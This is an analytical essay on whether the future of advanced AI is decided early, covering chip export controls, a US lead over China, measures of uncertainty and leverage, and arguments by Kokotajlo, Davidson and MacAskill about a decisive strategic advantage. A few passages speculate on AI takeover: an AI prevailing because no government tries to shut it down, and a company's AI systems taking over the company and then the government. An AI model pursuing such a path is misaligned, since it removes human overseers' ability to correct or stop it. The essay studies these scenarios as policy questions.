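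From the outside, this would look like an ordinary policy dispute that the more cautious side lost. The AI would not yet have a decisive strategic advantage, since a determined government could still shut it down. It would win because no government tried. These scenarios therefore better support the claim that earlier choices matter than scenarios in which the AI is already too strong to stop.

Kokotajlo also thinks history offers a precedent, because it was pretty clear by 1700 that Western culture would come to dominate the world. The Industrial Revolution began only around 1760, and world economic growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Yet by 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans from forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and could push around many of the kingdoms there that they didn't rule. In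 the year 1000 it was unclear whether Western culture, Eastern culture or neither would dominate. By 1700, he argues, other peoples could do far less to change the outcome than they could have in 1000 or even 1500.

This is his own reading of history, and 1700 may be too early a date. The Mughal and Qing empires were still among the richest and strongest states, and the British did not begin to rule Bengal until after 1757. The precedent also fits the rival view fairly well. Europe was so hard to resist in large part because of its ships, guns and forts, which it already had in 1700. People outside Europe lost control of their future long before economic statistics would have shown anything unusual, but only after Europeans had a military advantage at sea.

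Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies. He also reports an objection to the precedent from Paul Christiano, whose forecasts he was criticising, and takes it seriously. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products and could deploy them widely before much better systems appeared.

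Kokotajlo notes that the point of no return "probably won't literally be a day" but a longer period in which people gradually lose influence, and that this period may have begun years ago. The timing also depends on whose influence is meant, since a few worried researchers could lose theirs when governments stop listening to them, even if those governments could still close every data centre.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think governments can still influence the outcome. In *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario they recommend, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no single project gets an overwhelming lead, and would make it possible to undo progress if the deal broke down.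 So even people who expect an early point of no return may think that governments can postpone it.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) traces the chain from chips to power for the United States and China. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and argues that the United States and its allies have a very large lead in compute but only a small one in model quality. It says the lead in models is small because Chinese researchers are talented and Chinese laboratories use two loopholes: they smuggle American chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and they distil American models.

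Anthropic argues that governments might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed both loopholes. China would then wait until 2029 or 2030 for models as good as those American laboratories release in 2028. If governments did nothing, or relaxed the controls, Chinese models would be only a few months behind in 2028. They would also be cheap enough to win customers around the world, and the Chinese government could put them to use faster than its rivals.

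In its paper, Anthropic expects a lead in compute to grow into a lead in everything else. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, which let it do more with the same compute. As AI models do more of the research, the leader's models help build better successors, and the cycle speeds up. Anthropic therefore treats 2026 as a brief opportunity and concludes that decisions made that year "will determine the future of transformative AI".

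That conclusion is stronger than the rest of the paper supports. A two-year lead doesn't lastingly reduce uncertainty about the long run, so it isn't lock-in in that sense. Anthropic itself denies that the competition has a finish line at which one side conclusively wins, and it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

How much the extra months matter also depends on the speed of takeoff. In Bostrom's example of a takeoff that lasts a year, any lead of more than three months is enough. If progress is that fast, the United States might win even in Anthropic's bad scenario, where China is a few months behind. If takeoff lasts ten years, a two-year lead might not be enough. The policies would decide who wins only if takeoff is in between, or if China would otherwise overtake the United States, which Anthropic also warns about.

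Anthropic has an obvious interest in these policies. It competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips and models it wants to restrict, and the paper also asks the government to promote exports of American AI, which Anthropic sells. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to the competition with Chinese open-source models when Amodei again called for chip restrictions in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic was by then winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

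The paper's timing also helped, since it came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. But Anthropic had been making the same case for some time. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate the previous December, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told a Senate committee in June that China has excellent engineers, enormous energy resources and a government willing to spend, but that "the decisive factor is likely to be compute". Feith (2026) gives much the same reason as Anthropic, which is that access to chips limits the size of the models a laboratory can train and the number of experiments it can run.

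Some Chinese researchers also see the shortage of compute as a problem for China. Lin Junyang, a scientist at Alibaba, cited it when he put the chance that the world's leading AI company will be Chinese within five years at 20 per cent at most, according to testimony by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. His forecast is pessimistic for China but still leaves the outcome open.

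Policy has also kept changing since May. In November the Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips in foreign data centres, one of the loopholes Anthropic wanted closed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies. Rhodium expects Washington to follow a muddled path, without fully committing to either strict controls or trade. If so, chip policy is more like a series of decisions, each of which can partly undo the last, than a single decision that fixes the future.

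### Whether a chain this long can hold

A long chain of causes, each of them uncertain, should leave a good deal open at the end. Suppose that whoever is ahead in compute has an 85 per cent chance of doing faster research, and whoever is behind has a 15 per cent chance. Being ahead then raises the probability by 0.7. Call this the strength of the link, $d$. There are four links between export policy and the advantage: from policy to compute, from compute to the speed of research, from speed to the lead, and from the lead to the advantage. If each stage depends only on the one before it, then the early policy choice changes the probability of winning by

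$$\Delta = d_1 d_2 d_3 d_4$$

With all four links at 0.7, the change is 0.24. In a contest between two otherwise equal sides, a country would have a 62 per cent chance of winning with a good policy and a 38 per cent chance with a bad one. That would be a remarkable effect for one policy, but it would be far from settling the outcome. Even with every link at 0.9, a country with the bad policy would win about one time in six. These figures cover only who gets the advantage. If the link from who holds the advantage to how it is used also had a strength of 0.7, the early policy would change the chance of a given use by only 0.17.

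The best reply is that the links are not independent. In the Carnegie Endowment's account, more chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more research. Anthropic's argument about algorithms has the same structure. Several of the links also depend on whether AI progress comes mostly from compute, which is uncertain. If it does, more compute will bring faster research, bigger leads and a steeper takeoff, but if it doesn't, all of these links will be weak.

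Suppose the four links are equally likely to all have a strength of 0.95 or all have a strength of 0.45. The average strength is still 0.7, but the expected effect of the early choice rises from 0.24 to 0.43. The reply is therefore right that multiplying the averages understates the importance of early choices.

However, nearly all of the 0.43 comes from the case in which the links are strong, where the early choice changes the probability of winning by 0.81. In the other case, it changes the probability by only 0.04. If the links are correlated, then present chip policy either nearly decides who wins or hardly matters, and it is important to know which. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* leans towards the second possibility. It accepts that America's lead in compute would be decisive if only chips and a race to artificial general intelligence mattered, but argues that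 China has taken another route.

The first and last links in the chain also depend little on how much AI progress relies on compute. Whether export policy controls who has chips depends on smugglers, officials and Chinese chip factories. How the holder uses its advantage depends on its institutions and on how its developers trained its AI systems. Either link could fail even if all the links between them held.

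Some of the correlations may even be negative, so that success at one stage makes success at the next less likely. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who think that tighter controls could restrict China's access to advanced compute but that demand for affordable AI could speed up its move to domestic chips. A comfortable lead may also tempt the leader to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, while preserving the American lead. If companies in democracies did this and China did not, they would lose some of the months that export controls had gained them.

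## What it means for an outcome to be settled in advance

People who say that an outcome was settled early may mean that an observer could have predicted it, that earlier events caused it, or that by then nobody could have changed it. All three are often true at once. When a dam bursts, engineers can predict that the valley below will flood, the burst causes the flood, and nobody can stop the water. But each can be true when the other two are false. For example, evidence that compute predicts who will win an AI race doesn't show that rivals can no longer change the result.

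### Prediction, cause and control

Suppose a queen has spared every city she ever captured. Her enemies can predict before a campaign begins that she will spare the next one, and nothing that happens during the campaign changes this. The decision is still hers, because she could order her soldiers to burn the city.

An early event can also cause an outcome that nobody predicted and that many people could have prevented. One example is Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which let national courts refer cases to the European Court of Justice. When the Court began using these cases to expand its power, strong national governments could have confronted it, but Capoccia and Kelemen note that they chose not to. The Court's main doctrines did not take hold throughout the Community until 1979, more than twenty years after the treaty.

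Suppose two countries agree to settle a border dispute with a device triggered by radioactive decay, which gives each an equal chance of winning. Once the device is running, nobody can change the result. But nobody can predict it either, and nothing that happened beforehand made one country more likely to win. All the uncertainty disappears the instant the device produces a result, although nobody makes a decision at that instant.

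According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, people tend to confuse determinism with predictability and with fate. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, whereas fatalists believe that some events will happen no matter what anyone does. If determinism is true, a president's decision to share power has causes from before the president was born, but it doesn't follow that the country would have shared power whatever the president decided.

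Political scientists usually call an outcome "contingent" if it could have gone another way, but this word is ambiguous too. Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, found eight uses of it, including chance, free will, dependence on something else and unpredictability, and scholars often conflate several of them. In one of his examples, a hunter with excellent aim fires at a buck and misses because a gust of wind blows a branch into the bullet's path. The miss looks like chance to the hunter, but someone who knew about the wind and the branch could have predicted it. Similarly, an AI race may look close to outsiders when the head of a laboratory knows of a secret breakthrough that makes the result nearly certain.

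Judgements made afterwards have the opposite problem, because everyone then knows who won. Some methodologists hold that the real probability of a past event is always 1 or 0. Dunning replies that commanders who review a successful mission still think carefully about whether it had been likely to fail. The historian Henry Turner, whom Capoccia and Kelemen quote, complained that explaining history by impersonal causes gives whatever happened "a spurious air of high probability". Whether an outcome was predictable depends on what people could have known at the time.

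### How much uncertainty each stage resolves

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, or in any question with two equally likely answers. Two tosses have four equally likely results, which is two bits of uncertainty.

A question contains less than one bit if one answer is more likely than the other. An answer with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so an answer that had a 50 per cent chance carries 1 bit, one that had a 25 per cent chance carries 2, and a certain one carries none. The uncertainty of the question is the average surprise:

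$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

If one of two answers has a 90 per cent chance, it carries 0.15 bits of surprise and the other carries 3.32. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.47 bits.

Suppose that two contenders, A and B, are equally likely to win a race for a decisive strategic advantage, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about who will win. Governments and companies then allocate compute in a way that gives one contender a 90 per cent chance, which resolves 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47. One contender then gains the advantage, which resolves the remaining 0.47 bits. Finally, the holder either dominates everyone else or shares power. If these are equally likely, the holder's choice resolves 1 more bit, which is half of the 2 bits in total.

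Suppose instead that observers know the contenders well enough to predict with 95 per cent confidence what each would do with the advantage. The uncertainty about the holder's conduct is then only 0.29 bits, and the total uncertainty is 1.29 bits.

| Stage | Bits resolved if the holder's conduct is a coin toss | Bits resolved if it is 95 per cent predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation of compute | 0.53 | 0.53 |
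| Arrival of the advantage | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The holder's choice | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Total | 2.00 | 1.29 |

The allocation of compute is the same in both cases, but it resolves about a quarter of the uncertainty in one and two fifths in the other. The allocation and the holder's choice resolve equal amounts when observers can predict the holder's conduct with about 88 per cent confidence. Above that level, the allocation resolves more. So in this example, whether the future is settled early depends on how well people can foresee what the holder will do.

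How much is settled in advance also depends on which outcome people care about. Suppose they only want to know whether the winner will dominate or share power, not who wins. If both contenders would behave the same way, knowing which one was allocated the compute doesn't help predict this. But if A is 95 per cent likely to dominate and B is 95 per cent likely to share, the allocation resolves 0.42 of the 1 bit of uncertainty, and the arrival of the advantage and the holder's choice each resolve about half of the rest.

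A fifty-fifty forecast of how the holder will use the advantage may only mean that nobody has studied the question properly. According to a review of *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a book edited by Collier and Munck, David Waldner wants scholars to look harder for indirect causes, rather than fall back on contingency, when a cause works in some cases and not in others. Someone who studied a government's laws and its leaders' past behaviour might become 80 per cent confident about how it would use the advantage. The holder's choice would then resolve 0.72 bits of uncertainty instead of 1, although nothing about the holder had changed.

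### Who could still change the result

Bits measure what observers learn, so leverage needs a measure of its own. A simple one is the difference between the highest and lowest probability that an actor could give an outcome $Y$ by choosing among its options $a$:

$$L = \max_a P(Y \mid a) - \min_a P(Y \mid a)$$

Only realistic options should count. For historical research, Capoccia and Kelemen recommend a "minimal-rewrite rule", under which scholars might consider only policies that were available and that the people involved discussed and narrowly rejected.

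If a single official could allocate the compute in the example, and so set A's chance of winning at either 90 or 10 per cent, that official would have leverage of 0.8 over who wins. The holder has leverage of 1 over whether to share power. This is true whether observers put the chance of sharing at 50 or 95 per cent, because a predictable holder can still choose otherwise. So the holder can have complete control over the outcome even when the choice resolves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty.

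The arrival of the advantage resolves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, but much of this may be luck, such as which laboratory finds an important algorithm first. If so, nobody can do much to influence it.

A choice can also have considerable leverage while resolving very little uncertainty about the outcome. In the earlier example of export policy, a good policy gave a country a 62 per cent chance of winning and a bad one gave it 38 per cent, so the leverage was 0.24. Yet learning which policy the country had chosen would resolve only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about who would win. A government deciding what to do should still consider this policy, even though a historian looking for the moment when the result became clear would pass over it.

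In practice, legislators, export officials, chipmakers, investors and cloud companies all have some say in how compute is allocated, so no single official decides it. If five of them could each move A's chances by 16 percentage points, they would together have the full 0.8 only if they all pushed in the same direction. Each has only a little leverage early on, but once someone has the advantage, the holder has nearly all the leverage, and others have only as much as the holder allows. Anyone who doesn't expect to be the holder or to influence it therefore has good reason to act early, even if the holder's choice will matter more.

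Early actors have more leverage over how the holder uses its advantage if they can predict what each contender would do. If contenders A and B are equally likely to share power, the official who allocates compute has no leverage over whether the winner shares it. If A is 95 per cent likely to dominate and B is 95 per cent likely to share, the official has leverage of 0.72. The holder can still choose either, so early actors can gain leverage without late actors losing any.

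A holder could also give up its own leverage. In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who uses future technology to become so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. Before the change, he is like the queen who always spares cities, predictable but free to do otherwise. Afterwards, he has no real option to change course, though from the outside he and the queen might look alike for centuries.

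### Influence across the whole of history

Philosophers have had a similar argument about much longer periods. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history", because humanity was gaining enormous powers and might destroy itself before it spread to other planets. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tried to make this precise by defining a time's influence as the expected good a person could do then by spending a unit of resources directly, instead of investing it for later.

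Influence here depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics, but didn't bother. That person was highly influential despite changing nothing. Danger alone does not make a time influential. If the risk of extinction were high but nobody could reduce it, the period would interest historians but would not affect what anyone ought to do.

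People also have to know what their choices could affect. In MacAskill's terms, a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. The customs official who suggested Article 177 was in much the same position. Early choices about chips could also turn out to be important in retrospect, even though no one could have used them on purpose. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage would probably know much better what depended on its choice.

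MacAskill thinks that people's influence over the future has generally grown over time because they have become better informed. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium, and held moral views that most people now find appalling. They would have done better to pass money on to people today than to spend it trying to improve the distant future. By the same reasoning, people today might do well to leave the biggest decisions to better-informed successors. But this works only if they can pass resources to people who will use them well, and they may have no say in who gets a decisive strategic advantage.

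Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, asks how later people could have more influence than earlier ones, since causes come before their effects and earlier people shape later ones. He answers that MacAskill's definition of influence excludes investment, and that MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more impartial altruists as investment. Yet MacAskill seems to count lasting changes to a society's values, for example through religious institutions, as direct spending, and Mogensen finds no clear principle that separates the two.

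A government that steers AI compute towards a contender with good courts and a free press affects the future through what that contender later does. If effects that pass through later people don't count, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage has nearly all the influence by definition, but if they do count, early governments may have a lot as well. MacAskill accepts in a footnote that people who live before a lock-in could be very influential if they could shape the values of those alive when it happens.

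Mogensen also finds a tension between what people could do and what they would do. Mistaken moral beliefs made people in 1600 less likely to do the good they could have done, but didn't reduce how much they could have done. He suggests asking what people would have achieved if they had tried to do the most good, using their beliefs to predict their choices and ours to judge the results. Someone with a cruel creed and a decisive strategic advantage would score very badly on this measure, because trying to do good would lead them to cause terrible harm. That person would still have complete leverage, so expected good is a poor guide to who can decide the outcome, though it is useful for choosing whom to help.

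In an earlier version of his argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill gave a more practical test. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give extra resources for direct work to an altruist who cares about the long-term future and lives at the first time than to one who lives at the second. In 2020 he added that influence depends on the person as well as the time, since a poor farmer in the Central African Republic might be unable to use the opportunities that even the most influential time offers. By this test, the years before anyone has a decisive strategic advantage look like the better time for almost everyone to have extra resources. An extra million dollars can pay for research on chip smuggling now, but might buy an outsider no influence once a single government is in control.

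MacAskill concludes that the present is probably not the hinge of history. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that any one person is among the million most influential starts at one in a hundred million. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely to appear if the person is that influential as if they are not. A well-run medical trial with a just-significant result might provide a factor of three. He also suspects that people overrate the importance of their own times. Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, urged him to conquer the rival Chinese states at once because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin did conquer them, but its dynasty then lasted only about fifteen years.

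Mogensen replies that the low starting figure depends on assuming an enormous future, when the people who call this a hinge do so largely because the future might be cut short. Let $N$ be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later. The right starting probability is the average of $1/N$, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of $N$. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, then

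$$E\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) \geq 0.1 \times \frac{1}{7700}$$

or about one in 77,000. That is still low, but ordinary evidence could raise it a good deal. In any case, base rates of this kind can't help to decide between the allocation of compute and the arrival of an advantage a few years later, because the same generation would live through both.

### Why having causes does not make the advantage a mere consequence

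A decisive strategic advantage could still decide the future even though it would have causes, such as chips, money and lax regulation. Every juncture has causes. The Depression helped to bring about the German crisis of January 1933, but a dozen men still had a real choice to make. If having causes kept an event from being decisive, early choices such as the allocation of compute would not be decisive either, since they have causes too.

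A better argument would show how little those causes left open. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney call an event critical if it was both contingent and causally important. By contingent they mean that people had not expected it, and by causally important they mean roughly that it came close to being necessary or sufficient for the outcome. An event can easily have only one of these properties. For example, an important cause may be one that everyone expected.

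Both properties matter in the example of the two contenders, where one possible outcome is that A wins and dominates. If A has the compute, the chance of this outcome is 45 per cent when A is equally likely to dominate or not, and about 86 per cent when A is 95 per cent likely to dominate. Without the compute, the chance is less than 10 per cent in either case. The compute is therefore close to necessary for A's domination, but close to sufficient only if people can foresee A's conduct. A's victory is strictly necessary, but it is hardly contingent once A has the compute, because observers already expect it with 90 per cent confidence. A's decision to dominate is contingent if the odds are even, but barely so if they are 95 to 5.

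García-Montoya and Mahoney add that an important cause of a contingent outcome must itself be contingent. If everyone had long expected A to have the most compute, and A then did something astonishing with its advantage, the compute alone could not explain the surprise. Their alternative is a gradual explanation, in which many small causes contribute to the same outcome and no single event is critical. An AI company could come to dominate this way, through a long series of ordinary investments and permissive rulings, without anyone making a decisive choice.

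The European Court's rulings of 1963 and 1964 were less critical than Article 177 because the Court would probably have made them later anyway, not because they had causes. The same test applies if the holder of a decisive strategic advantage at first declines to dominate. That decision would matter little if the holder's situation would soon push it to dominate anyway. It would matter enormously if it left the world permanently different, even if a long chain of causes led to it.

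## Whether an early lead grows or fades

If leads in AI grow by themselves, whoever has the most compute now will probably gain the decisive strategic advantage, and the people who set chip policy today are choosing who gets it. If leads fade, the early leader is still the most likely to gain the advantage, but others could overtake it until late. A lead might also last only while somebody works to protect it, in which case the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

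### Thirty years ahead of everyone else

In a 2019 essay on the AI Impacts site, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that AI would develop like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but disputed that this would prevent one project from getting a decisive strategic advantage. Many people who expect this kind of development think growth would be continuous and shared by many projects, with technology spreading between them through trade and theft. They conclude that no project would get a decisive advantage, because its rivals would be only slightly weaker and could join forces against it.

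Kokotajlo's argument starts with war. He applied the chess rating scale to countries. On that scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years before. Iron-hulled steamships, he argued, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, in roughly the sense that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together.

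Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and these are guesses. One reader objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel because industry in 1910 could not have supplied enough. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be right.

If a 30-year lead was enough at the speed of the Industrial Revolution, then 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and less than four months when it is 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. But the leader would have to keep its lead as progress sped up, and the usual objection is that this would require producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined.

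Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which each project can use every published idea plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 published ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of nine rivals has 80. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival only 1,080, even though the rivals have up to 720 secrets between them. If having more ideas makes it easier to find new ones, the gap widens, even though the leader produces only a small part of the world's innovations.

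This requires keeping secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common when research sped up, because spies and employees would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought secrets were much harder to keep in a whole economy than in one laboratory. He also thought that investors, a parent company or a government would support a secretive laboratory for about five years without profits.

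He saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if progress was as gradual as his opponents expected. In his illustration, the leader begins a year ahead and loses half of that lead to spying, leaks and sales. He compared the remaining six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Six months is worth 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then, so for much of his range the leader would have less than a 30-year lead.

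Rivals could also form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A successful coalition would be another project that might get the advantage itself. Readers also objected that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less than those that sell, so in an economy growing that fast, its backers would soon be poor compared with other projects' backers. Kokotajlo accepted that this would shrink the lead, but pointed out that a government could tax the whole booming economy to pay for a secret project.

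### Ahead in ideas, ahead in months

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo writes that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused being ahead in ideas with being ahead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would get further ahead in ideas while its lead in years stayed the same.

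Real projects get most of their ideas from elsewhere. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, Kokotajlo says, the gap in time shrinks dramatically as both projects speed up. For example, suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead and both projects gain 100 ideas a year, so its lead is one year. Progress then becomes ten times as fast. Each year, both projects gain 900 public ideas, while the leader finds 100 of its own and the follower finds 80. After a year the leader is 120 ideas ahead, but the follower now gains 980 a year and could make up the difference in about six weeks.

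One reader asked whether the power to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. In this example, the choice of measure makes no difference. Thirty years of progress at the old speed is 3,000 ideas, which would take three years at the new speed, and the leader has 4 per cent of what it needs on either measure. Faster progress shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has, when both are measured in time.

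The leader would benefit from making a larger share of the progress itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the leader in the example finds 30 per cent of its new ideas itself, and the follower still finds 8 per cent as many ideas as the leader gains from all sources. To get 3,000 ideas ahead, the leader would need about 13 years at ten times the old speed, or about 16 months at a hundred times. Kokotajlo's guess is therefore plausible at the top of his range of speeds but doubtful at the bottom, unless the extra ideas also speed up the leader's research.

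A commenter thought the correction left the main claim intact, since gradual progress could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but thought his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to stay far ahead. Another commenter suggested that secrets would be easier to keep than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and spying depend on social processes that would speed up less than research. Kokotajlo thought this would help the leader but did not know whether it would help enough. He gave no new percentage, but said a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past.

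Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano turned out to disagree less than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo, however, had imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than by fighting it. He thought the company's own AI systems would probably have taken over the company first.

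### Outgrowing the world

A country might also get a decisive strategic advantage without fighting or spying, if its economy grew to produce nearly all of the world's output. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

Economies have lately doubled in size about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. But once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Davidson thinks growth would then keep accelerating, although he notes that most economists do not expect this. In his illustration, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

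$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2, \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is output at the start and $k$ sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 8 and 1, and $k$ is 0.01. After 10 periods the larger one produces $8/(1-0.8) = 40$ and the smaller one $1/(1-0.1) = 1.11$, so the ratio of their outputs has risen from 8 to 36. After 12 periods it is 176. The formula gives the larger country infinite output at 12.5 periods, so it must stop applying before then.

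The smaller country is always 87.5 periods behind, but the ratio still grows, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy economy. Davidson's more realistic example is a country whose output is 50 per cent larger than its rival's. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, that puts it 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, so its output is 128 times its rival's. The lead grows like this only if the follower has to make every discovery for itself.

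Whether AI research would accelerate like this depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this with $r$, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if $r$ is below 1, continues at the same rate if $r$ is 1, and accelerates if $r$ is above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A follower six months behind could then be missing as much as five years of progress at today's speed.

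The estimates rest on limited data, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the acceleration. They think an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but that diffusion could help preserve checks on power.

Davidson considers four objections to his own argument. The first is that a country with 25 per cent of world output, like the United States, could not outgrow the rest of the world on its own, because the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. It would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 70 per cent.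 The same increase would give China two thirds. The United States and its main allies together already produce just over half of world output.

But a bloc with a bare majority of world output would take a long time to become dominant. By the same formula, a bloc that started with 50.5 per cent would be only 1.2 times as large as the rest of the world after growing tenfold, and 3 times as large after growing a hundredfold. To dominate sooner, it would have to start with a much bigger share.

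No country is self-sufficient. The United States could not make advanced chips alone without first rediscovering what ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, already knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could recover quickly if output was doubling every year or faster. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that kept it ahead. But the calculation for a sudden end to trade assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of output. If a leader with 60 per cent fell to a third of its former output while the others fell only to half, the two sides would produce the same amount.

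Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology spreads from the leader to its rivals. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. He thinks OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of how performance rose with more computing, made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also distil any model they can buy access to, and take apart any robot or chip they can get.

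Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI do not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. However, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a leader who pauses stays ahead longer than its lead suggests, because diffusion slows as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy.

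The leader's companies would spread its technology. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

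The last objection is that a trading bloc that excludes others sets a precedent for excluding some of its own members, as with Bostrom's conspirators. If 51 of 100 people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a single country from outgrowing the rest, because its government can prevent half its economy from breaking away. Members of a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might also trust each other not to split it.

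### Choosing to stop the copying

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. Its government would have to forbid sales that made its own citizens richer, including sales to friendly democracies, until rivals could no longer catch up. An early lead in compute would make it possible to outgrow the world, but someone would still have to decide to do it later, probably when the technology was already making their country rich.

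Forethought describes two groups that might make the effort. One is a small group that has seized power in a coup and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. The other, which Davidson considers the most likely, is the United States and its allies, who could extend their existing export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Anthropic already urges democracies "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up" (the Chinese Communist Party). So governments could make the choice before anyone has built superintelligence. But restricting chips in 2026 is not the same as deciding to keep robots and medicines from the rest of the world ten years later.

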